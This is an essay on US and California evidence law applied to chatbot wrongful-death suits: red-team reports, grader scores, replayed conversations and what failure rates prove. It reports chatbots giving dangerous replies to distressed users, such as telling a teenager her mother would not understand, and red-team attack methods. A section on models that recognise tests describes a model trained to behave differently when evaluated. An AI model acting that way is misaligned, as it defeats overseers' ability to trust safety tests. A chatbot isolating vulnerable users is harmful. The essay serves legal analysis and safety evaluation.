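The developer can respond to the three sample transcripts by invoking Rule 106. When one party introduces part of a document, the rule lets the other have the jury see any other part that in fairness belongs with it. Under an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023, reprinted in Carolina Academic Press' *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence* (2023), this applies even if the added part is hearsay. Jurors might then also read some of the 340 conversations in which the grader found no violation. Either side could also present all 400 in a table,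 because Rule 1006 now makes a summary of voluminous records admissible whether or not the records themselves are in evidence, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*.

Families also object to evidence as prejudicial. In California's social media litigation, the companies and the teenagers suing them have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. A chatbot developer that disputes causation will want to present the same kind of evidence.

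### Authentication

The parents must show that the report is what they say it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the report genuine. A developer that handed over the report from its own files will rarely succeed in disputing its authenticity. In *Orr v. Bank of America* (2002), the Ninth Circuit noted that courts treat documents a party produced in discovery as authentic when the opposing party offers them as evidence. In California, the parents can also authenticate the report by showing that the developer acted on it as genuine, for instance by citing it in the launch memo. Lawyers usually agree on authenticity before trial.

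For transcripts pulled from a database, Federal Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produced the records accurately, so no engineer has to come to court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that the certificate does not settle whether the results are reliable. California presumes that a printout accurately represents the data in the computer until the other side offers evidence that it doesn't.

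The user's own chats are easier to dispute, because anyone can fake a screenshot. The committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fakes. A party that calls an item fabricated would first have to present evidence for that claim, and the other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. Brinsa reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) that the committee discussed deepfakes in Boston on 15 October and has not approved the draft. The rule would seldom matter in a chatbot case, because the parties can check a screenshot against the developer's server logs.

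### Why a chatbot's reply is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that it is true. Courts distrust it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Under both the federal rules and California's code, only a person can make a "statement". In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map pin that Google Earth placed from GPS coordinates was not hearsay, because a program had placed it. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly about red-light camera data in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

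The transcripts would survive a hearsay objection even if a chatbot counted as a person. When the chatbot tells the girl that her mother would not understand, the parents want to prove that the chatbot wrote those words, not that they are true of the mother. The tester's messages are fiction, so the parents are not offering them as true either.

Red-teamers sometimes ask a model why it gave a bad answer, and it may reply that its safety training weakens in long conversations. If the parents offered that reply as a true account of the cause, the hearsay rule would probably not bar it. A judge should still exclude it, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its own behaviour without access to the real cause.

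The grader's marks are also machine output, so the proper objection is to their reliability. Marks that a human reviewer corrected are a person's statements, as are the report's text and the tester's comment.

### The tester's comment and other people's reports

Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) excludes an opposing party's own statements from the definition of hearsay. The exclusion covers statements an employee, however junior, made while employed there about matters within the scope of the job. If the developer objects that one red-teamer doesn't speak for the company, that affects only how much weight jurors should give the red-teamer's comment. A federal judge would very probably admit the whole report as evidence that what it says is true.

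California's rule is narrower and could change the result for the San Francisco families. Section 1222 of the Evidence Code covers only statements by people the company authorised to speak for it on the subject, and courts look closely at how senior they were. In *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America* (1997), the Court of Appeal admitted remarks by high-ranking executives. A red-teamer on a one-year contract is far less senior. The families could still offer the comment to show that the company had been warned, because that use does not depend on whether the comment is true. To prove with it that the chatbot was dangerous, they would look for a senior manager who endorsed it, perhaps by replying "agreed" in the chat channel.

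In California, the failure rate may also be admissible under the business records exception to the hearsay rule, which covers records made routinely, in a trustworthy way and at about the time of the events they describe. California's exception is for records of an "act, condition, or event", which includes a count of failed conversations but not a prediction that a child will get hurt. The federal exception expressly includes opinions.

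| Document | Federal court | California court |
|---|---|---|
| Staff red-team report, offered by the family | Admissible in full as the developer's own statement | Rate: probably admissible as a business record. Comment: as proof of warning, or for its truth if a senior person adopted it |
| Report by a tester the developer hired | Admissible if the tester was its agent or had authority to report for it | Admissible if the tester had authority to speak for it |
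| Report by an independent evaluator | Hearsay, unless it qualifies as the evaluator's business record or the developer adopted it | Much the same, with less room for opinions |
| Report by a government tester | Factual findings from an investigation authorised by law, unless untrustworthy | Recorded observations, but usually not conclusions |
| The developer's own favourable test, offered by the developer | Admissible if routine; probably not if run for the lawsuit | The same |

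A company cannot use the opposing-party rule to introduce its own statements, but it can try to introduce them as business records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried this with its engineer's account of a collision. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to admit the account because the railway's business was running trains, and the account was mainly useful in litigation. A developer therefore has a better chance of getting a reassuring benchmark admitted if it ran the benchmark before launch than if its lawyers ordered it.

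An independent evaluator's report is the hardest to get admitted. The parents can call the evaluator as a witness, or argue that the developer adopted the findings by publishing them in its system card. Their expert may also rely on the report if other experts in the field reasonably would, but Rule 703 strictly limits how much of it jurors hear. In California, an expert may not present case-specific facts from someone else's hearsay as true. The state's Supreme Court set this rule for criminal trials in *People v. Sanchez* (2016), and appeals courts have extended it to civil trials.

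A new federal rule makes it easier to use an outside tester's earlier statements as proof when the tester contradicts them at trial. Suppose a freelance red-teamer wrote that the chatbot was "not safe for minors" but testifies that it was fine. Until recently, jurors could treat the earlier comment as proof only if the tester had made it under oath, and otherwise only as a reason to doubt the tester's testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended an amendment that removed this limit. The amended Rule 801 took effect on 1 December 2026 under an order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), and it applies to pending cases where that is just and practicable. California has had a similar rule for decades, so if a San Francisco tester disowned the comment on the witness stand, it would be admissible as proof that the chatbot was unsafe for minors.

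### Repairs made after the injury

The red-team report was written before the boy's death. Suppose that after his death the developer reran the red-team conversations, wrote an analysis of what went wrong, and released an update that cut the failure rate to 2 percent. The parents would like jurors to conclude that the old version was defective because the company could and did fix it.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a party from using a measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the injury less likely. The usual justification is that companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs (a later section covers how far that is true). The developer's motive is irrelevant, so an update it had planned for months gets the same protection as an emergency patch.

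California's section 1151 bars evidence of measures taken after an accident only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff was hurt in an accident with an off-road vehicle and blamed its aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer afterwards switched to malleable iron. The state's Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because strict liability does not depend on negligence or culpability. It also doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep one repair out of evidence. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court extended *Ault* to warnings added after an accident. Federal rule-makers took the opposite view in 1997, when they amended Rule 407 to bar evidence of later measures as proof of a product defect.

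Whether a case is in state or federal court could make a large difference in the ChatGPT cases. *Ault* lets the Raines use the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which OpenAI reported in its August 2025 post, as evidence that GPT-4o's design was defective. Most federal judges apply Rule 407 even to state-law claims, so a family suing over the same model in federal court would probably have to leave that evidence out.

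The *Ault* rule also depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. If Judge Schulman decided that it is a service, the families would mainly have negligence claims left, and section 1151 would bar them from using the later fixes to prove negligence. If both kinds of claim reach the jury, the judge will have to tell jurors to consider the fixes when deciding strict liability but ignore them when deciding negligence. Few jurors are likely to manage that.

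Neither rule covers a change made before the injury. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025, after the deaths of Adam Raine and Alice Carrier but before Mathias Habib's. The update is therefore a later measure only in the first two cases.

Rule 407 also has exceptions. The parents may use the update to prove that a safer design was feasible, if the developer disputes that, or to contradict a witness. An executive who testifies that the chatbot had the best safeguards anyone could build can be asked about the version released six weeks later. A careful defence lawyer will concede that the fix was feasible and prepare the witness to avoid calling the safeguards the best possible.

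### Later tests and post-mortems

Most courts do not treat tests run after an accident as remedial measures, because a test measures a fault without repairing it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), the Tenth Circuit held that Rule 407 did not cover a stress test the manufacturer carried out after a crash. A federal court in California reached a similar result in *Fasanaro v. Mooney Aircraft* (1988), distinguishing repairs from the first steps towards finding out whether repairs are needed.

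Developers will cite *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), in which the Ninth Circuit treated a police department's internal investigation and disciplinary proceedings as remedial measures. But that case concerned whether to punish an officer, a decision closer to a remedy than a benchmark run is. Courts would probably admit the hypothetical developer's rerun and the part of the post-mortem that explains the cause. A federal judge would probably redact the post-mortem's recommendations and any description of the update.

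Some published results include scores from before and after a fix. In OpenAI's October 2025 addendum, the old version of GPT-5 Instant scored 27.3 percent on mental health, and the updated version scored 92.6 percent. In a federal trial over an earlier death, a judge could admit the first score and exclude the second. The Raines' 73.5 percent figure for GPT-4o is easier to admit under these rules because it measures the old model, even though OpenAI published it after Adam's death.

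### An expert who reruns the benchmark

The parents will also want proof that the launched version behaved like the one the red team tested. Their expert gets access to the model snapshot and replays each of the 400 conversations five times.

Under federal Rule 702, the parents must persuade the judge that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the opinion rests on sufficient facts, that the methods are reliable, and that the opinion reliably applies them to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that they must show each of these is more likely than not because, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury. The advisory committee's parent body, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), has since approved for public comment a draft that would add the same standard to Rule 104(a), which governs a judge's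 preliminary findings generally.

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges consider whether a method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. A benchmark rerun does well on most of these factors. The developer can repeat it on the same snapshot, five runs show how much the results vary, and a protocol written in advance supplies the standards. Peer review is the weak point if the prompts are secret. But the developer will find it awkward to call the method unreliable after using it to decide whether to launch.

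Replaying a long conversation is harder because each of the tester's messages in the original test answered the chatbot's previous reply. If the chatbot now replies differently at the second turn, the tester's old third message may make no sense. The expert could keep the whole old conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and ask only for a new final reply. That measures how this version responds at the dangerous moment, but not whether the conversation would have reached that point with this version. Alternatively, a person or another language model could play the teenager in a new conversation, which is more realistic but harder to repeat exactly. Either method is defensible if it supports the expert's conclusion.

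Most disputes will concern that conclusion. An expert may safely testify that the launched version failed 13 percent of these runs, but goes well beyond the data by adding that the chatbot therefore had a 13 percent chance of failing this boy, as a later section explains. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the opinion is too great.

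In California, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) also makes the trial judge a gatekeeper. A small maker of dental implants claimed that it would have become an industry leader. Its expert estimated the lost profits by comparing it with the actual leaders, and his highest estimate exceeded $1 billion. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge had properly excluded this opinion as speculative. A judge must exclude an opinion that the material the expert relies on cannot reasonably support, but may not exclude one merely because another expert is more persuasive. An extrapolation from 400 provocative conversations to all of ChatGPT's users would be speculative in the same way as the dental expert's comparison.

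California also has a separate test for new scientific techniques. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), they must be generally accepted among scientists in the field. A developer might argue that automated red-teaming is such a technique. If people read the chatbot's replies, the parents can answer that sending messages and reading replies is easy to understand, and that jurors can read the replies themselves.

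### Scores given by another AI model

An expert with 2,000 replies to mark may use a language model as the grader. Rule 702 covers this use of AI, so the expert has to show that the grader is reliable. The usual way is to have people, preferably clinicians, mark a sample without seeing the grader's marks. Without this check, the expert can't answer the question about error rates. If the reviewers call 30 of 200 replies dangerous and the grader catches only 24 of those, the expert can tell the jury that the grader misses about a fifth of dangerous replies.

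The developer will ask which model did the grading, what instructions it had and whether anyone can repeat the result. The expert should save the instructions and every score, and use a grader that will still be available at trial. Companies change or withdraw commercial models within months, so a model with downloadable weights is safer. The developer will also object if a competitor made the grader, and the plaintiff will object if the developer made it.

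The instructions given to an AI model can bias its results. In a Texas trial over a factory explosion, lawyers for the victims confronted an expert for the manufacturer 3M with one of the prompts he had given ChatGPT, "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (September 2026), the lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80 percent of his report. Opposing lawyers could challenge evaluation results in much the same way if the grader had been told to "find the failures."

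A judge would probably admit scores from a validated grader and exclude those from an unvalidated one. The expert can often avoid a dispute over the grader by having a clinician read the replies instead. At two minutes a reply, one clinician could read all 2,000 final replies in about 67 hours, which is not much work for a wrongful-death case.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it is unclear what happens when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert, for example through a technician who pressed a button and brings the printout to court. In June 2025 the federal rule-makers approved a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would hold such "machine-generated evidence" to the same standards as expert testimony.

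The proposal drew two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Supporters included the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union, which told the committee that parties are already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The main argument in favour, given in the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, is that AI output often works like expert testimony, so it should have to be equally reliable.

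Critics attacked the wording and the need for a rule. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, pointed out that any computer printout is literally machine-generated. It added that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, the opposite of its purpose. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also objected, arguing that the rule was overly broad, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that a few commenters wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet for a rule to address. One witness had searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony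 in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026).

That search is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge has no reason to write an opinion about an AI printout if nobody objects to it. But the complaint about the wording was sound, and the committee largely accepted it. On 7 May 2026 it declined to advance the rule and revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, with exceptions for other convincing proof. It would also require notice to the other side. Under a draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. Lawyers can already use that list to question an AI grader under Rule 702.

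Proposed Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In September, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure listed it only as under continued consideration. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

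The revised rule would have a limited effect on the red-team report. It would not apply to the sample transcripts, because the parents offer the chatbot's replies as examples of its behaviour, not as expert conclusions. It could apply to the grader's marks, because deciding that a reply is dangerous is the kind of judgment an expert makes. If the parents offered the 15 percent figure without an expert, the developer could argue that they must first prove that its own grader is reliable. The parents would answer that the developer adopted the figure when its red team put it in the report, and that the rules on an opposing party's statements do not require proof of reliability.

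## Working out what a test score proves about defect and causation

Once a judge has admitted a test result, the jurors have to decide how much it proves. The developer's lawyers will point to the tests the chatbot passed, the family's lawyers will point to the ones it failed, and both are likely to overstate what the results show.

Suppose a developer sends its chatbot 520 prompts about self-harm and gets no dangerous reply. The chatbot may still fail occasionally, because 520 tries can easily miss a rare failure. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three estimates the highest failure rate consistent with no failures, at 95 percent confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of tries. Here that is 3/520, or 0.58 percent (the exact formula gives 0.57). If the true rate were higher, the test would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding no failures. At 0.57 percent, the chatbot would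 fail about 5,700 times in a million conversations like those in the test.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one idea. Kaur (2026) gives the usual correction in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten, and the results within a family had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts. The upper limit would then be roughly 1.1 percent.

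### How far one result should move a juror

A likelihood ratio states how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model fails at some rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. For a test of *n* prompts without a failure, the ratio is:

((1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate))^*n*

For exactly one failure, it is:

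(higher rate ÷ lower rate) × ((1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate))^(*n* − 1)

With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate over the lower is 0.77 after a clean result and 1.54 after one failure. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way, so both results are weak evidence. A juror who began by thinking both rates equally likely should put the probability of the higher one at 44 percent after the clean result and 61 percent after the failure. The 61 percent depends on starting from even odds and on a lawyer's choice of which two rates to compare, although it may look like proof on the balance of probabilities.

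| Rates compared | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the top row, even a single failure favours the developer. A chatbot that failed 1 percent of the time would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one suggests a lower rate. At this test size, zero failures is stronger evidence than one failure when the higher rate is above 0.133 percent, and weaker evidence when it is below. A developer can therefore fairly cite zero failures against a claim that its chatbot often gives dangerous advice, but that result is almost worthless against a claim that it does so once in 10,000 conversations.

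Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds with a given testing budget. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure could not halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate was below about one in 72,000. An expert cannot raise the ceiling by rescoring or regrouping the same replies.

If the dispute is whether the chatbot can produce a certain reply at all, one failure that an expert can reproduce settles it, however many clean results there are. This will matter most when an executive has said under oath that the chatbot never gives such replies.

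### Chosen prompts and repeated attempts

A clean result limits the failure rate only for conversations like those in the test, so, as Kaur points out, it sets no limit on failures in ordinary use unless someone shows that the two kinds of conversation are alike. Failure rates from a test don't carry over directly to ordinary use either. In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes its tests on mental health and self-harm as closer to a "worst case", typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly.

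A model that scores better on hard prompts may not behave better in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models to the next. The hard prompts had predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as often as random guessing would. Thirteen cases are few, but the finding weakens any argument, from either side, that relies on a hard-prompt score alone to show what users experienced.

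The researchers had more success with replayed conversations. They took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply, and had the new model write another. This predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error in the predicted rates as a factor of 1.5, though the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. A family should ask for any such estimates the developer has, because they come much closer to the real failure rate than a benchmark does.

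Their main limitation is that they can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thinking. If that share still holds, a model that mishandled one in 100 of those messages would be at the limit of detection. An expert would do better to replay only conversations about suicide.

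Red-team success rates are hard to interpret because teams count success in different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that one attack method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and a rival on 31 percent. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and its inventors scored only the most promising reply. The rival was scored on a single reply. If each try has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 392 tries have a 98 percent chance of at least one success. A launch memo reporting that "90 percent of attacks succeeded" may therefore describe a chatbot that refuses nearly every try.

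The same arithmetic can help a family's case. A teenager who talks to a chatbot every night also gives it repeated chances to fail, without meaning to. If each risky exchange has an independent 1 percent chance of a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in 200 such exchanges is 87 percent. A developer's 99 percent pass rate is therefore much less reassuring for this user than for someone who asks once.

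Some attacks work on almost any model, so their success is weak evidence of a defect. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a method succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, so a success multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by only 1.06. If the method worked on just 10 percent of acceptable models, the factor would be 9. A family relying on a red-team log should therefore have its expert try the same attacks on a chatbot with better safeguards. The expert should also count a series of 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, as one attempt.

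### Errors in grading

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a grader's missed failures and false alarms together distort a score:

reported rate = (share of dangerous replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − true rate))

If a grader catches 80 percent of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, a true failure rate of 1 percent becomes a reported rate of 2.8 percent. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. The grader may also make different mistakes on different models. In another of the paper's examples, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80 percent accurate on each, yet the reported failure rates are 46 percent and 60 percent. An expert who compares two chatbots needs to check the grader on both.

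Measurements of real graders vary widely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four graders with people's labels on 6,642 replies, nearly all produced by attacks, and finds that the graders often did little better than chance. That sample was unusually hard because it contained only replies that another automatic grader had marked as harmful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that graders from two companies agreed on 95.2 percent of 250 replies, but most of those replies were plainly harmless. The published counts imply that the graders agreed on only 14 of the 26 replies that at least one of them marked as unsafe. A lawyer who hears "95 percent agreement" should ask how often the graders agreed about the unsafe replies.

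Automated graders may be less reliable on self-harm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they do better with explicit harms such as violence than with bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. A reply to a distressed teenager is often closer to bad advice. Clinicians who rated replies to sensitive conversations for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The defence will argue that a "failure" is often a matter of opinion. The family can answer by counting only clear failures, such as replies that help a user hide an injury, and accepting a lower failure rate.

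### The tested model and the product people used

The tests behind published scores usually leave out some of the hidden instructions, memory and filters that shape ChatGPT's replies to a real user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its disallowed-content tests without system-level safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. The missing filters would make the product safer than the score suggests, while a long memory of intimate conversations might make it more dangerous, and testing the model alone can't show which effect is larger.

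Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, made another comparison, between users who describe every problem at once and users who mention them in passing. Three mental health support workers helped them write nine scenarios, all built on the same everyday conversation of 21 messages. In each, the user gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either together in the last message or one at a time. The support workers also decided how strongly a good reply should respond. GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59 percent of conversations when the signs came together and in 3 percent when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell only from 97 to 87 percent.

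This is a much cleaner comparison than the one between GPT-4o's scores of 100 and 73.5 percent, because the user disclosed the same things in both versions. Both versions ran to 21 messages, so the comparison does not measure the effect of conversation length. The 3 percent figure also does not mean that GPT-5.5 was dangerous in the other 97 percent of conversations. None of the signs amounted to a crisis, the standard was demanding, and the model still suggested some form of support in 71 percent of the spread-out conversations. The study better supports a claim that a chatbot overlooks gradual signs of distress than a claim that it encourages suicide.

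*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) finds that concerning replies became more common as simulated mental health conversations went on, especially when the simulated user wanted to depend on the chatbot.

Testing the wrong snapshot can also change the result greatly. On the same set of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, OpenAI measured failure rates of 23 percent for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 9 percent for the October version.

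### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test records from real conversations. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test record as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Among the commercial models, each company's newest did best.

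A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence on both recognition and behaviour change. Hua and colleagues trained a model to change its behaviour when it recognised a test, so the effect is possible. But Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

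A family can't dismiss a good score just because models in general can spot tests. It needs evidence about the model in the case, such as better behaviour on artificial prompts than on replayed conversations. Replays are hard to spot, because GPT-5.2 classed only 5.1 percent of them as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real conversations. It classed almost all of the traditional tests OpenAI tried as tests, but these included many artificial coding tasks, so a self-harm test built from real chats might be less obvious.

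### Comparing two versions to show a safer design

A failure rate alone doesn't show that a design is defective, because every chatbot fails sometimes. For the risk-benefit test, an expert who compares the failure rates of two versions should also run a set of harmless conversations on both, to measure how many more needless refusals the safer version produces.

In December 2025, Anthropic published this kind of comparison for three of its own models. The first three rows show the share of appropriate replies in tests on suicide and self-harm.

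| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations, continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |

The three models perform almost the same on single messages, but in longer conversations Opus 4.5 failed about a third as often as Opus 4.1. It wrongly refused only 0.075 percent of harmless requests, or three in 4,000, though the refusal test used single messages and may miss needless caution later in a conversation. The defence can reasonably reply that Opus 4.5 is newer and that its improvement may reflect research nobody had done when the older model came out. The comparison shows what was possible in late 2025, which doesn't establish what a developer could have built in 2024.

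Testing one model with and without a safeguard that was available at the time is more convincing. Peart and colleagues suggest running their conversations on a single model with two system prompts, one of which tells it to attend to the user's wellbeing. A developer can change a system prompt in an afternoon, so it would struggle to argue that this design was infeasible. Other safeguards take more work. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system whose performance did not measurably decline in conversations of up to 18 turns, which suggests that the usual decline is avoidable. In May 2026 OpenAI described updates that help ChatGPT notice risk emerging over time. A family whose relative died earlier would have to show that something similar was already feasible, and the rules on later repairs may limit its use of the update as evidence.

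False refusals will be the developer's main argument against any stronger safeguard. Conversations about suicide are rare, so even an accurate filter may interrupt more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Some interruptions do harm, since a person who finally mentions suicidal thoughts may take a refusal as rejection. In a Mental Health UK survey cited by Peart and colleagues, 20 percent of people who used chatbots for their mental health said one had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 9 percent said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These figures are self-reported, but they give the defence evidence of a benefit to put before the jury.

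The family can answer that a safeguard can leave the conversation open, as a banner with a helpline number does, instead of refusing. The trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests is not fixed either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refused fewer harmless ones.

### General and specific causation

A design can be defective without having caused a particular death, so the family must also prove causation. They must show that the product can cause this kind of injury (general causation) and that it caused this death (specific causation).

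Test results provide part of the proof of general causation. They can show that a chatbot sometimes discourages suicidal users from seeking help, but the family must also show that such replies can change what people do. Peart and colleagues cite two relevant studies. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, those given a deliberately sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. In a four-week trial with 981 people, heavier chatbot users were lonelier and socialised less, though lonely people may use chatbots more. Neither study concerns suicide, and an experiment that could settle whether chatbot replies contribute to it would be unethical. An expert would have to combine these studies with clinical knowledge of how encouragement or isolation affects people in a crisis.

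Specific causation is harder to prove, and a chatbot's failure rate is the wrong kind of number for it because it counts bad replies, not injuries. In drug cases, plaintiffs sometimes prove specific causation with injury statistics. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court applied California law and required families relying on such statistics to show that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If a drug exactly doubles a risk, half of the injured users would have been injured anyway, so the risk must more than double before the drug is more likely than not to have caused a given user's injury. A failure rate can't be used in this calculation, since a chatbot could fail in 15 percent of conversations and harm nobody, or fail in one of 10,000 and contribute to a death.

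A family can instead offer an expert who considers the possible causes of the individual death. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer, California's Court of Appeal held that such an expert does not have to rule out causes that are merely possible. In a suicide case, however, the other causes are often well documented, as OpenAI says they are in Adam Raine's. California's standard jury instruction also says that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so jurors have to consider whether the same person would have died even with a safer chatbot.

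### Replaying the user's conversation

The chat log shows what the chatbot wrote to this person, which a failure rate can only suggest. It also shows the order of events and sometimes the user's reaction. If a teenager writes "okay, I won't tell my mom" after the chatbot advises against telling her, that reply is better evidence of causation than any benchmark could provide. The defence will use the same log, including every message in which the chatbot recommended getting help.

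An expert can then replay the conversation on the stored snapshot, with the user's settings and memory, and collect many new replies to the message at issue. If 40 of 50 replies are dangerous, the one the user received was typical of the design. If only one is, the developer can argue that the user's reply was a rare exception, but even a rare failure may be evidence of a defect when millions of people use the product. Running the same test on a safer version shows what the user would probably have read instead.

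The method has a bias that can hurt the family's case. A model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently already written, so a safer version that takes over after 300 bad replies may do worse than it would have done from the start. Anthropic compares changing a model's direction mid-conversation to steering a ship that is already moving. An expert can reduce this bias by also replaying the conversation from several earlier points, but must then guess more about what the user would have said.

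### From a score to a conclusion

In the invented case of the 16-year-old, the parents' expert replayed the red team's 400 conversations five times each on the version the boy used. The automatic grader marked 260 of the 2,000 final replies as dangerous, or 13 percent. Clinicians then read a random 200 of the replies and found 30 dangerous ones. The grader had caught 24 of the 30 and wrongly flagged two others. Correcting for these errors gives a failure rate of 15 percent.

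The five replies to each prompt tend to be similar, so with a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 replies carry about as much information as 667 independent ones. The range is roughly 11 to 19 percent after allowing for this correlation and for the small number of replies the clinicians read. This range applies only to conversations like the red team's.

The expert next turns on a filter that the developer had built before launch but left out of the product. The failure rate falls from 15 to 3 percent, while needless interruptions in 2,000 harmless conversations rise from 4 to 18, or from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. If one in 1,000 real conversations resembled those in the failure test, and the chatbot failed at the same rate in them, the filter would prevent about 120 dangerous replies per million conversations and cause about 7,000 more needless interruptions. The jurors have to decide whether about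 58 needless interruptions are too many for each dangerous reply prevented. Many would probably accept that number if an interruption is only a message with a helpline number.

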